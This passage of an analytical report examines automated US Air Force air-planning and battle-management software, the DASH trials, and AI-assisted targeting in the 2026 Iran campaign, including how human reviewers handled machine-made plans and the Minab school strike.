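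- Can Base North get HERON 21 into the air 20 minutes earlier, with bombs suited to a bridge?

The entry that most deserves attention, OSPREY 31, didn't change. With six aircraft and eight aim points, the staff had to give up one target. The program dropped the second-ranked target, the depot, and kept the third, the radio station. With another tanker, the F-15Es could have attacked the depot instead. A reviewer who looked only at a list of changed entries wouldn't see OSPREY 31 and would miss the only real choice in the plan.

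A planner that takes targets strictly in order also treats the top target, in effect, as worth more than any number of targets below it, since it will assign its last aircraft to that target even if the same aircraft could have hit two others. This method avoids the difficulty that troubled the control theorists, because nobody has to give targets numerical values. But staff officers who rank one target just above another may not mean that the difference in value is so large.

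SCHARP's published algorithms also lack the penalty for change that McCorry and Morse had proposed. The algorithms could therefore reshuffle missions for a small gain, even when crews are already preparing to fly them.

### Guidance in percentages

A commander can steer SCHARP without editing individual missions. The user enters the share of all sorties that should go to each role, a list of preferred roles for each squadron whose aircraft can do several jobs, and the earliest and latest times for attacking each target. The user can set these times so that, for example, northern targets are attacked in the morning and southern ones in the evening. The program converts the shares into new unit contracts, plans the day, and shows summary figures on what the developers call "baseball cards". The commander can then change the shares and compare the results.

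The program allocates sorties to strike first. It takes them from squadrons that list strike as their first preference until it has enough. If those are not enough, it turns to squadrons that list strike second, and so on. It then repeats the process for close air support and each of the other roles, using the remaining sorties.

Suppose three squadrons can fly 40 sorties in total, and the program can divide a squadron's sorties between roles. Squadron A has 16 and prefers strike, then air defense. Squadron B has 12 and prefers air defense, then strike. Squadron C has 12 and can only suppress enemy air defenses.

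| Role, in the order the program fills it | Share requested | Sorties requested | Sorties allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Suppressing enemy air defenses | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Air defense | 30% | 12 | 8 |

Strike takes all 16 of A's sorties and four of B's, which leaves eight for air defense. Four of C's sorties go unused because C can do nothing else. A and B have 28 sorties between them and the commander wanted 32 for their two roles, so some shortfall was unavoidable. But the fixed order puts all of it on air defense. If the program had filled air defense first, strike would have been four short instead.

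A commander who asked for 30% air defense and got 20% should know that before approving the plan. Comparing the requested and planned percentages takes a few seconds and is probably the most useful check on a plan of this kind. The summary figures are less reassuring, because two plans with similar figures can have different targets.

### How much control planners kept

Lawrence said DARPA had tried to let planners direct the process and still understand the result. He told AFCEA that a planner who just presses a button and receives a plan will "never end up liking" it. Russ and Valente had heard the same from military planners in the 1990s.

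SCHARP's users could ask for one mission at a time or for the whole order at once. They could choose the measure for comparing bids, change the guidance and edit the finished plan. In the fully automatic mode, however, the program generated everything without guidance along the way, and users could change the plan only at the end. They would then face the same kind of long document as a reader in 1991, but with no colleague who could explain why a squadron had been given a particular job.

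Another contractor, Systems & Technology Research (STR), handled planning in RSPACE's last phase. Its vice president, Eric Jones, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BAE Prepares to Demo Autonomous Air War Planning Software* that STR's software offered autonomy on a sliding scale. It is unclear whether STR's software included SCHARP, so a result for one should not count as evidence for the other.

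### DIRECT and the demonstrations

BAE Systems supplied the part of RSPACE that monitored air plans. Its Distributed, Interactive, Command-and-Control Tool (DIRECT) used an existing plan to project each aircraft's position, its remaining fuel and weapons, and the enemy defenses it might meet. During the operation, DIRECT updated these projections with data from the aircraft and alerted duty officers when events departed from the plan. Afterward, users could replay the day to see where things had gone wrong.

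DIRECT resembled a plan critic before take-off and, once aircraft were flying, the warning system that McCorry and Morse had imagined, but it did not choose missions. If MULE 11 took off late, software of this kind could calculate that HERON 21 would run short of fuel an hour later and warn someone in time to find another tanker.

The final demonstration was planned for a week in August or September 2019 at an Air Force facility. Michael Schneider, BAE's chief scientist on the project, said it would test whether DIRECT could read in an air battle plan, assess it before, during and after execution, and measure how far the missions had diverged from it. Jones also wanted to hear what operators thought of dividing the work among several sites. The demonstration would mostly show whether the software worked, not whether officers who used it found more errors.

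BAE Systems (2021) later called the program "highly successful" and said that DIRECT would become the Air Force's key mission planning system. The company reported several live demonstrations with operational units and data, and a move from research to the Air Force in less than five years for about $13 million. It also said that DIRECT needed "orders of magnitude" less bandwidth than traditional military data links. These claims come from the seller, and the announcement includes no figures for errors caught, false alarms or time saved. DIRECT assessed plans made elsewhere, so the term "mission planning" overstates its role.

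DIRECT, the monitoring tool, was also the first part of RSPACE that DARPA submitted to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit in Boston that decided what could enter the air operations centers. It was the only part Lawrence had submitted when he spoke to AFCEA, and he hoped the planning tools would follow. There is no good evidence that they did, so the half of RSPACE that composed missions may never have left the laboratory.

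### Lockheed Martin's upgrade and the larger modernization

By then the Air Force had been trying to replace parts of TBMCS for years. In December 2012 Lockheed Martin began work on the Air Tasking Order Management System (ATOMS). According to AFCEA's *U.S. Air Force Races to Modernize Critical Battle Control System*, ATOMS was to completely replace the TBMCS applications for planning the order and for changing it during execution, as well as the Master Air Attack Plan Toolkit. Captain Scott Gross, who managed the project, compared the old system to DOS and the new one to Windows. The first of three releases was meant only to reduce risk, and the whole upgrade was due by March 2015.

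Lockheed Martin promised "a ton of automation" from ATOMS, by which it meant that people would plan, replan and report faster. Nothing in the company's description suggests that ATOMS would have chosen missions.

The upgrade belonged to a larger effort to modernize the whole air operations center. In March 2012 Northrop Grumman had won a contract worth up to $504 million to design and deliver new software and networks, with fielding planned at eight centers. The Air Force first called this generation of upgrades 10.2. It never replaced the existing system, Increment 10.1. The Air Force moved much of the work from contractors to its own programmers, restarted the effort in 2017 and now calls the upgrades Block 20.

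SCHARP could send its plans to ATOMS, so ATOMS existed in some form. But in November 2022 the air operations center in Qatar was still using TBMCS with the attack planning toolkit, which ATOMS should have replaced more than seven years earlier.

### Kessel Run's programs in Qatar

Kessel Run began with separate tools. Jigsaw helped planners match tankers with the aircraft that needed fuel, and Slapshot did similar work for fighters and bombers. KRADOS, the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite, linked these and other programs through shared data, so a planner working on F-15s could see which tankers were available. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the suite had nine applications.

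The 609th Air Operations Center in Qatar, which directed American air operations in the Middle East, was the first customer. Katz and Ising (2021) report in *Kessel Run Deploys KRADOS to Air Operations Center* that the unit complained in November 2020 that TBMCS "continues to give us problems" and asked when it could have the new suite. The unit received a test version the following month. The center's commander, Colonel Frederick Coleman, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* that a misplaced comma could crash all of TBMCS. He acknowledged that his unit was taking some risk by using KRADOS before it became the official system.

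One article on the first operational use of KRADOS, in May 2021, says both that the center had used the suite to build an order and that the suite had "not yet produced a specific ATO". Volpe's official announcement, *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally*, probably explains the contradiction. It says that the staff used KRADOS for the master air attack plan, which precedes the detailed order. Kessel Run's *AFCENT's 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite* reports that the center stopped using TBMCS 18 months later, on 20 November 2022, and that its staff then built tasking and airspace orders without it for the first time.

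Coleman expected KRADOS to speed up the work and reduce the number of people needed, but gave no figures for either. He also rejected the idea that one person could someday "sit in a Starbucks" and make an order alone, because a commander would still need a team of experts to advise on the decision.

Shared data should prevent some errors, because nobody has to retype a time from one program into another, and the programs cannot hold conflicting versions of a record as the two TBMCS databases could. But a wrong entry reaches every program that reads it, and comparing the programs will not reveal the mistake. Neither Coleman nor Kessel Run has published error counts for orders before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

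The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) could not give a verdict on Block 20, the upgrade that includes KRADOS. Its fiscal year 2023 entry, *Air Operations Center*, records three sessions at which official testers watched staff use the upgrade, but none was meant to produce enough data for a verdict. The next year's entry, which has the same title, adds two more sessions and a major exercise, again without a verdict. The Air Force wanted to wait until the software was mature enough to cover every kind of conflict, and there was still no approved strategy for testing it.

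By the end of that fiscal year, the staff in Qatar had been building real orders with KRADOS for 22 months. The Air Force, by contrast, had required TBMCS to pass an official test before using it. Kessel Run's method of releasing software early and fixing it with its users catches faults that testers miss. But it is a poor way to discover faults that users don't notice, such as an order that looks right but differs from the approved plan.

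### What was in service in late 2026

The Air Force has retired TBMCS at the center in Qatar but apparently not everywhere. In April 2021, Breaking Defense reported a plan for KRADOS to replace it completely at about two dozen centers, but DefenseScoop still described TBMCS as in use by American air wings in August 2023. In 2024, the test office called Increment 10.1, the generation that includes TBMCS, the "currently fielded backbone" of the centers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center* still listed Increment 10.1 as the fielded version in February 2026, with KRADOS starting to reach other centers. Most likely, then, the centers use a mix of the two systems in late 2026, so the software behind an order depends on which headquarters wrote it.

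Gordon (2026) reported in June, in *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran*, that the center that had gone furthest with the new software had taken a direct hit during the war with Iran, the kind of attack RSPACE's sponsors had feared. Coleman had argued five years earlier that the Air Force could not keep its whole headquarters in one vulnerable building, and that cloud software would let a staff in South Carolina or Virginia take over part of the day's planning. The damage supports his first point but does not by itself show how well the software supported a staff that had to work elsewhere.

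Kessel Run has started on a successor. DefenseScoop's *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers* reported in February 2026 that the unit wanted artificial intelligence to speed up decisions at the Air Force's 21 centers, along with better ways to combine data from different sources. The announcement did not make clear whether the software would choose missions or only summarize reports. In May, Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026) reported that the effort was still in its early stages, with a request for information and two rounds of questions and answers. The timetable called for a final request for proposals in November 2026 and a contract in June 2027, two months before the current maintenance contract runs out.

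## How people judged machine-made plans in Air Force trials and the 2026 Iran campaign

Kessel Run's tools leave the choice of missions to people. In trials that began in 2025, the US Air Force had software propose ways to deal with a target or a threat, and an officer picked one. In its 2026 campaign against Iran, the US military used software to suggest the targets too, and the units and weapons to attack them. In both, "automated" meant that software proposed missions and people judged the proposals.

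### Four trials in Las Vegas

The trials belong to a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), and each lasts two weeks. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools while programmers watch. The programmers then write software to help them, and the battle managers try it in similar scenarios. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, described the first trial in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the second, and Henley (2026) describes the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes the fourth, which combined the tasks of the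 first three.

| Trial | Task | Participants | Time and number of options | Share workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions against a detected object are possible, permitted and desirable | Five software teams; US and Canadian battle managers | Decisions seven times as fast with software; three times as many valid answers | Software and people made errors at about the same rate |
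| July 2025 | Find the best weapon system for a known target | Seven software teams; US battle managers | People: 3 options in 16 minutes. Software: 10 in 8 seconds | About the same for both; one team's software about 70% |
| September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions, with supporting aircraft, fuel and routes | Seven software teams; US, Canadian and British operators | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | People 48%, best software 97% |
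| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Seven software teams; Air Force and Space Force operators | People: one task in 50 to 60 minutes. With software: five or six | Not published |

The trials tested battle management problems, not full air tasking orders. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the first three trials covered one, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A battle manager might need a weapon for one target, a second aircraft to support it and a data link between them. Nobody had to fit the answer into a day's plan with thousands of other flights competing for the same tankers, so even perfect scores would not show that software could write an air tasking order or that an officer could review one.

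Joining the tasks brings the trials a little closer to real planning, but it also lets errors accumulate. If each of three programs is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects the results in between, the whole chain is right 0.97³, or 91%, of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the chain is right 73% of the time. The Air Force was still analyzing the data from the May trial when DefenseScoop reported on it. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, also gives no share of workable options for a trial that Edwards (2026) reported that September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

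### Who decided that an option was workable

The 97% and 48% figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team in charge of the trials. He called the successful options viable and tactically valid, but the Air Force has not published who made that judgment or what test they applied, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the scoring was. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that the squadron hosting the trials analyzes the results, which is normal for an experiment.

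The comparison also sets the best of the seven programs, at 97%, against people in general, at 48%. The best of several results tends to overstate a program's true rate. If all seven programs had a true rate of 90% and judges scored 30 options from each, at least one program would score 29 or more out of 30 (97%) about three times in four. Luck of this kind can't explain a gap this wide, but the typical program may have been clearly worse than the best.

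The order of the trials also favored the software, because the battle managers always worked without it first and had more practice by the time they used it. In ISI's small trial at Fort Leavenworth, half of the officers had started with the tool to avoid this problem.

Trained officers produced workable plans less than half the time, which is surprising. The standard may have been strict or the deadline short. The problems also involved Army missile batteries, Navy ships, satellites and cyber attacks as well as aircraft, which may have made them harder for the officers. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the July trial, told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. If that explains the low score, it also casts doubt on the review, because people who can't plan well with those systems may not recognize a bad plan that uses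 them.

### Fast options with the wrong weapon for the weather

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, was more cautious. He gave the July figures of eight seconds and 16 minutes in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, the software had matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for clouds that would block the sensor's view. He expected a person would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

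His account is compatible with the official one, because software could be "on par with human performance" and still produce many bad options if people did too. Ohlund himself said that about 30% of one team's recommendations had failed, and that fixing one algorithm would have reduced this to below 10%. The 97% figure came two months later, from different software on a different task.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times as fast. He also reported 30 times as many options, while General Claude's figures imply about three times as many. Ohlund and Claude may have been describing different teams or different parts of the task. The software was clearly much faster, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

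The Air Force was partly responsible for the weather problem. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, said that some answers were wrong because the organizers had not given the software any weather data, which a person would consider automatically. In the September trial the simulation still could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. An option could therefore suit the simulated battle and count as valid but fail in real weather, and a score based on the simulation alone would not reveal the flaw.

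A valid option may also need more work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in September, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. A battle manager with 18 minutes to spare can finish such a plan, but may send it out as it is if the next five requests take up that time.

### Choosing among 300 options

In the July trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent 30 seconds on each option would need 50 hours to read one program's output.

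Battle managers did not try to review every option. They chose from a list that the software had ranked, often with reasons. This is sensible, but it means the ranking eliminates most options before anyone reviews them. If the software generates 300 options and an officer looks at only the top three, the other 297 are rejected without human review.

Extra options help only if the officer can tell good ones from bad. Suppose that 70% of options are workable, independently of one another, and that an officer goes down the list and takes the first option that looks acceptable. The officer never rejects a workable option. The chance of ending up with a workable one is then:

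| Share of bad options the officer recognizes | 1 option | 3 options | 300 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Half | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An officer who recognizes half of the bad options gains almost nothing from seeing 300 options instead of three. Training that officer to recognize the rest would help far more. In practice, the benefit of extra options is probably even smaller, because options from one program tend to share its mistakes. For example, if the program has no weather data, the same cloud will cause every infrared weapon on the list to fail.

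Better software also reduces the share of options that are bad, but not necessarily their number. If each time in the September figures is the time needed for one option, people produce about three options an hour, of which 1.6 are unworkable on average. Software producing one option a minute makes 60 in an hour, of which 1.8 are unworkable. The reviewer has about the same number of unworkable options to find, but among 20 times as many options.

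### What the Air Force measured about the reviewers

The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in July 2025. The U.S. Department of War said the findings confirmed that software can speed up decisions while people remain central to them, but it published no numbers. In the first trial, the evidence that operators felt more confident was anecdotal. Nguyen said she was skeptical at first but came to trust the software as she used it.

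Growing trust is a good sign if the software deserves it, but it does not show that operators can spot bad recommendations. To show that, the Air Force would have to report how often operators accepted unworkable options and how often they rejected workable ones. The published percentages describe the software's recommendations, not the operators' final choices. If 97% of the recommendations were workable, the reviewers improved the result if 99% of their choices were workable and made it worse if only 95% were. The trthe trial records may well contain the answer, because someone had to score the options.

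### Maven's part in the campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American part was called Operation Epic Fury. Its main planning software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence on one screen.

Before the campaign, Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it also identified the unit best placed to attack a target and generated courses of action with routes and weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a commander could then choose a strike package by clicking on the screen. After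 an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude, which the administration was already replacing because of a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Accounts differ on how much Claude did. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to generate and rank target lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scanned and summarized documents, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on its lists.

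None of these accounts explains how a strike chosen in Maven reached the daily air tasking order, or which software assembled that order. Stanley describes matching one target to one attack. The description does not cover tankers, airspace or how hundreds of attacks fit together, so it does not show that Maven wrote the whole air plan.

People had to approve the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defense official told the Post that legal advisers review each nominated target and that a three-star commander usually approves it. Albergotti adds that reviewers look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

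The number of targets limits how thorough one person's approval can be. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. A commander who gave each target one minute would need almost six hours a day, so the approving officer mostly relied on checks that other people had made. This does not prove that anyone approved targets blindly, because commanders can delegate and staff had prepared many of the targets years earlier.

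### A tool that warned aircraft of threats

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over Iran. According to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the tool takes Top Secret intelligence about threats, converts the relevant part to the lower Secret level and delivers it to cockpits and drone control stations. It does this in two or three seconds, while people would need 20 to 30 minutes. It is not a planning tool. Conley said that people were "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the process without handling every message.

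Speed is easier to defend in warning crews than in choosing targets. If a warning takes 20 minutes to arrive, a missile battery can fire long before then. A false warning usually leads only to a detour, and the crew can check it against what else they know. Missing a threat, or releasing a secret that should have stayed at the higher level, would be more serious. Conley did not say how many aircraft the tool had saved or how he had counted them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

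### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, about an hour after the bombing began, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 children died. Iranian state media put the total at 175 or more.

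A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, as The New York Times (2026) first reported on 11 March. Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2016 it was walled off and had separate entrances, and satellite images from 2017 show a play area. The agency still listed it as a military target, Just Security reports.

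In Minab, as in the Belgrade embassy bombing, reviewers relied on an old record even though somebody had the right information. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

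Target vetting might have caught the error. In this check, analysts confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but commanders can decide whether to request it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab.

In later and more damaging reporting, three sources told CNN that the target-development software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, review by exception worked until a person had to respond to the warnings. Although a program usually can't recognize a false fact, it can easily detect that a photograph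 is old, and in this case the age of the evidence was a very good reason to check it again.

Acting on the warnings would have taken time, but it was feasible. Maven and Claude reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent image, 50 analysts could recheck all 1,000 in one ten-hour shift. The United States chose when the war began, so it could have scheduled these checks beforehand without losing fixed targets such as buildings.

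### Whether AI or haste caused the strike

The causes are still in dispute, partly because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Most of what is publicly known therefore comes from anonymous officials. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). President Trump first blamed Iran and then said he was not certain (WRTV, *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*).

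Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and argue that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through an internet search. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Crootof (2026) also blames the Pentagon in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, and describes the strike as following a series of American mistakes in Afghanistan.

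Klare, by contrast, writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that Pentagon investigators named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. AI is the only cause given in Erfan's headline, which goes further than the investigators' reported findings.

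The false record was years older than the software that used it, so AI did not create it. A former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list before Maven. More plausibly, the software let the military assemble a large list faster than analysts could recheck old entries. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the general argument that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. If that happened in this case, both groups would be partly right, but only the unreleased review could show whether it did.

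The pace of the war itself is a weaker explanation. The missiles struck about an hour after the bombing began, and Albergotti's sources believe that staff had selected the site in advance, so they would not have needed to approve it during the fighting. If haste mattered, it was during the preparations, when planners added hundreds of locations to the target list within weeks.

### The dispute over speed and trust

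Cooper argues that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds, so commanders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". According to Klare, officials also value quick new target lists because they keep Iran from rebuilding what it has lost. Delay also gives surviving missile launchers more time to fire. The argument for speed is strongest for targets that move or shoot, and weak for a fixed building on the first day of a war.

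Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a research institute in London, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people come to rely on the machine. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, supports military AI but sees a similar danger of "short-circuiting critical human review". He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Faster software gives such a small group more to check.

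The Air Force also worries that its people will trust AI too little. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. In May, by contrast, Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*).

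Cooper and Amaral both want people to approve targets, but they disagree about whether approval at this speed is still a judgment. The share of targets approved would not settle the question. If a list of 1,000 targets contains ten mistakes, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the list, and so does one who rejects ten targets at random. Planting known errors, as with INSPECT, would distinguish the two reviewers, and so would publishing how many of the rejected targets were really wrong. The military has not publicly done either.

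Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for reform. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. How much this helps depends on what the AI reads. A language model that summarizes the target database will repeat an outdated entry, and may make it sound very convincing. The Decoder mentions the possibility of an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would add a separate source. Google Earth images from as early as 2017 show a play area at the Minab school.
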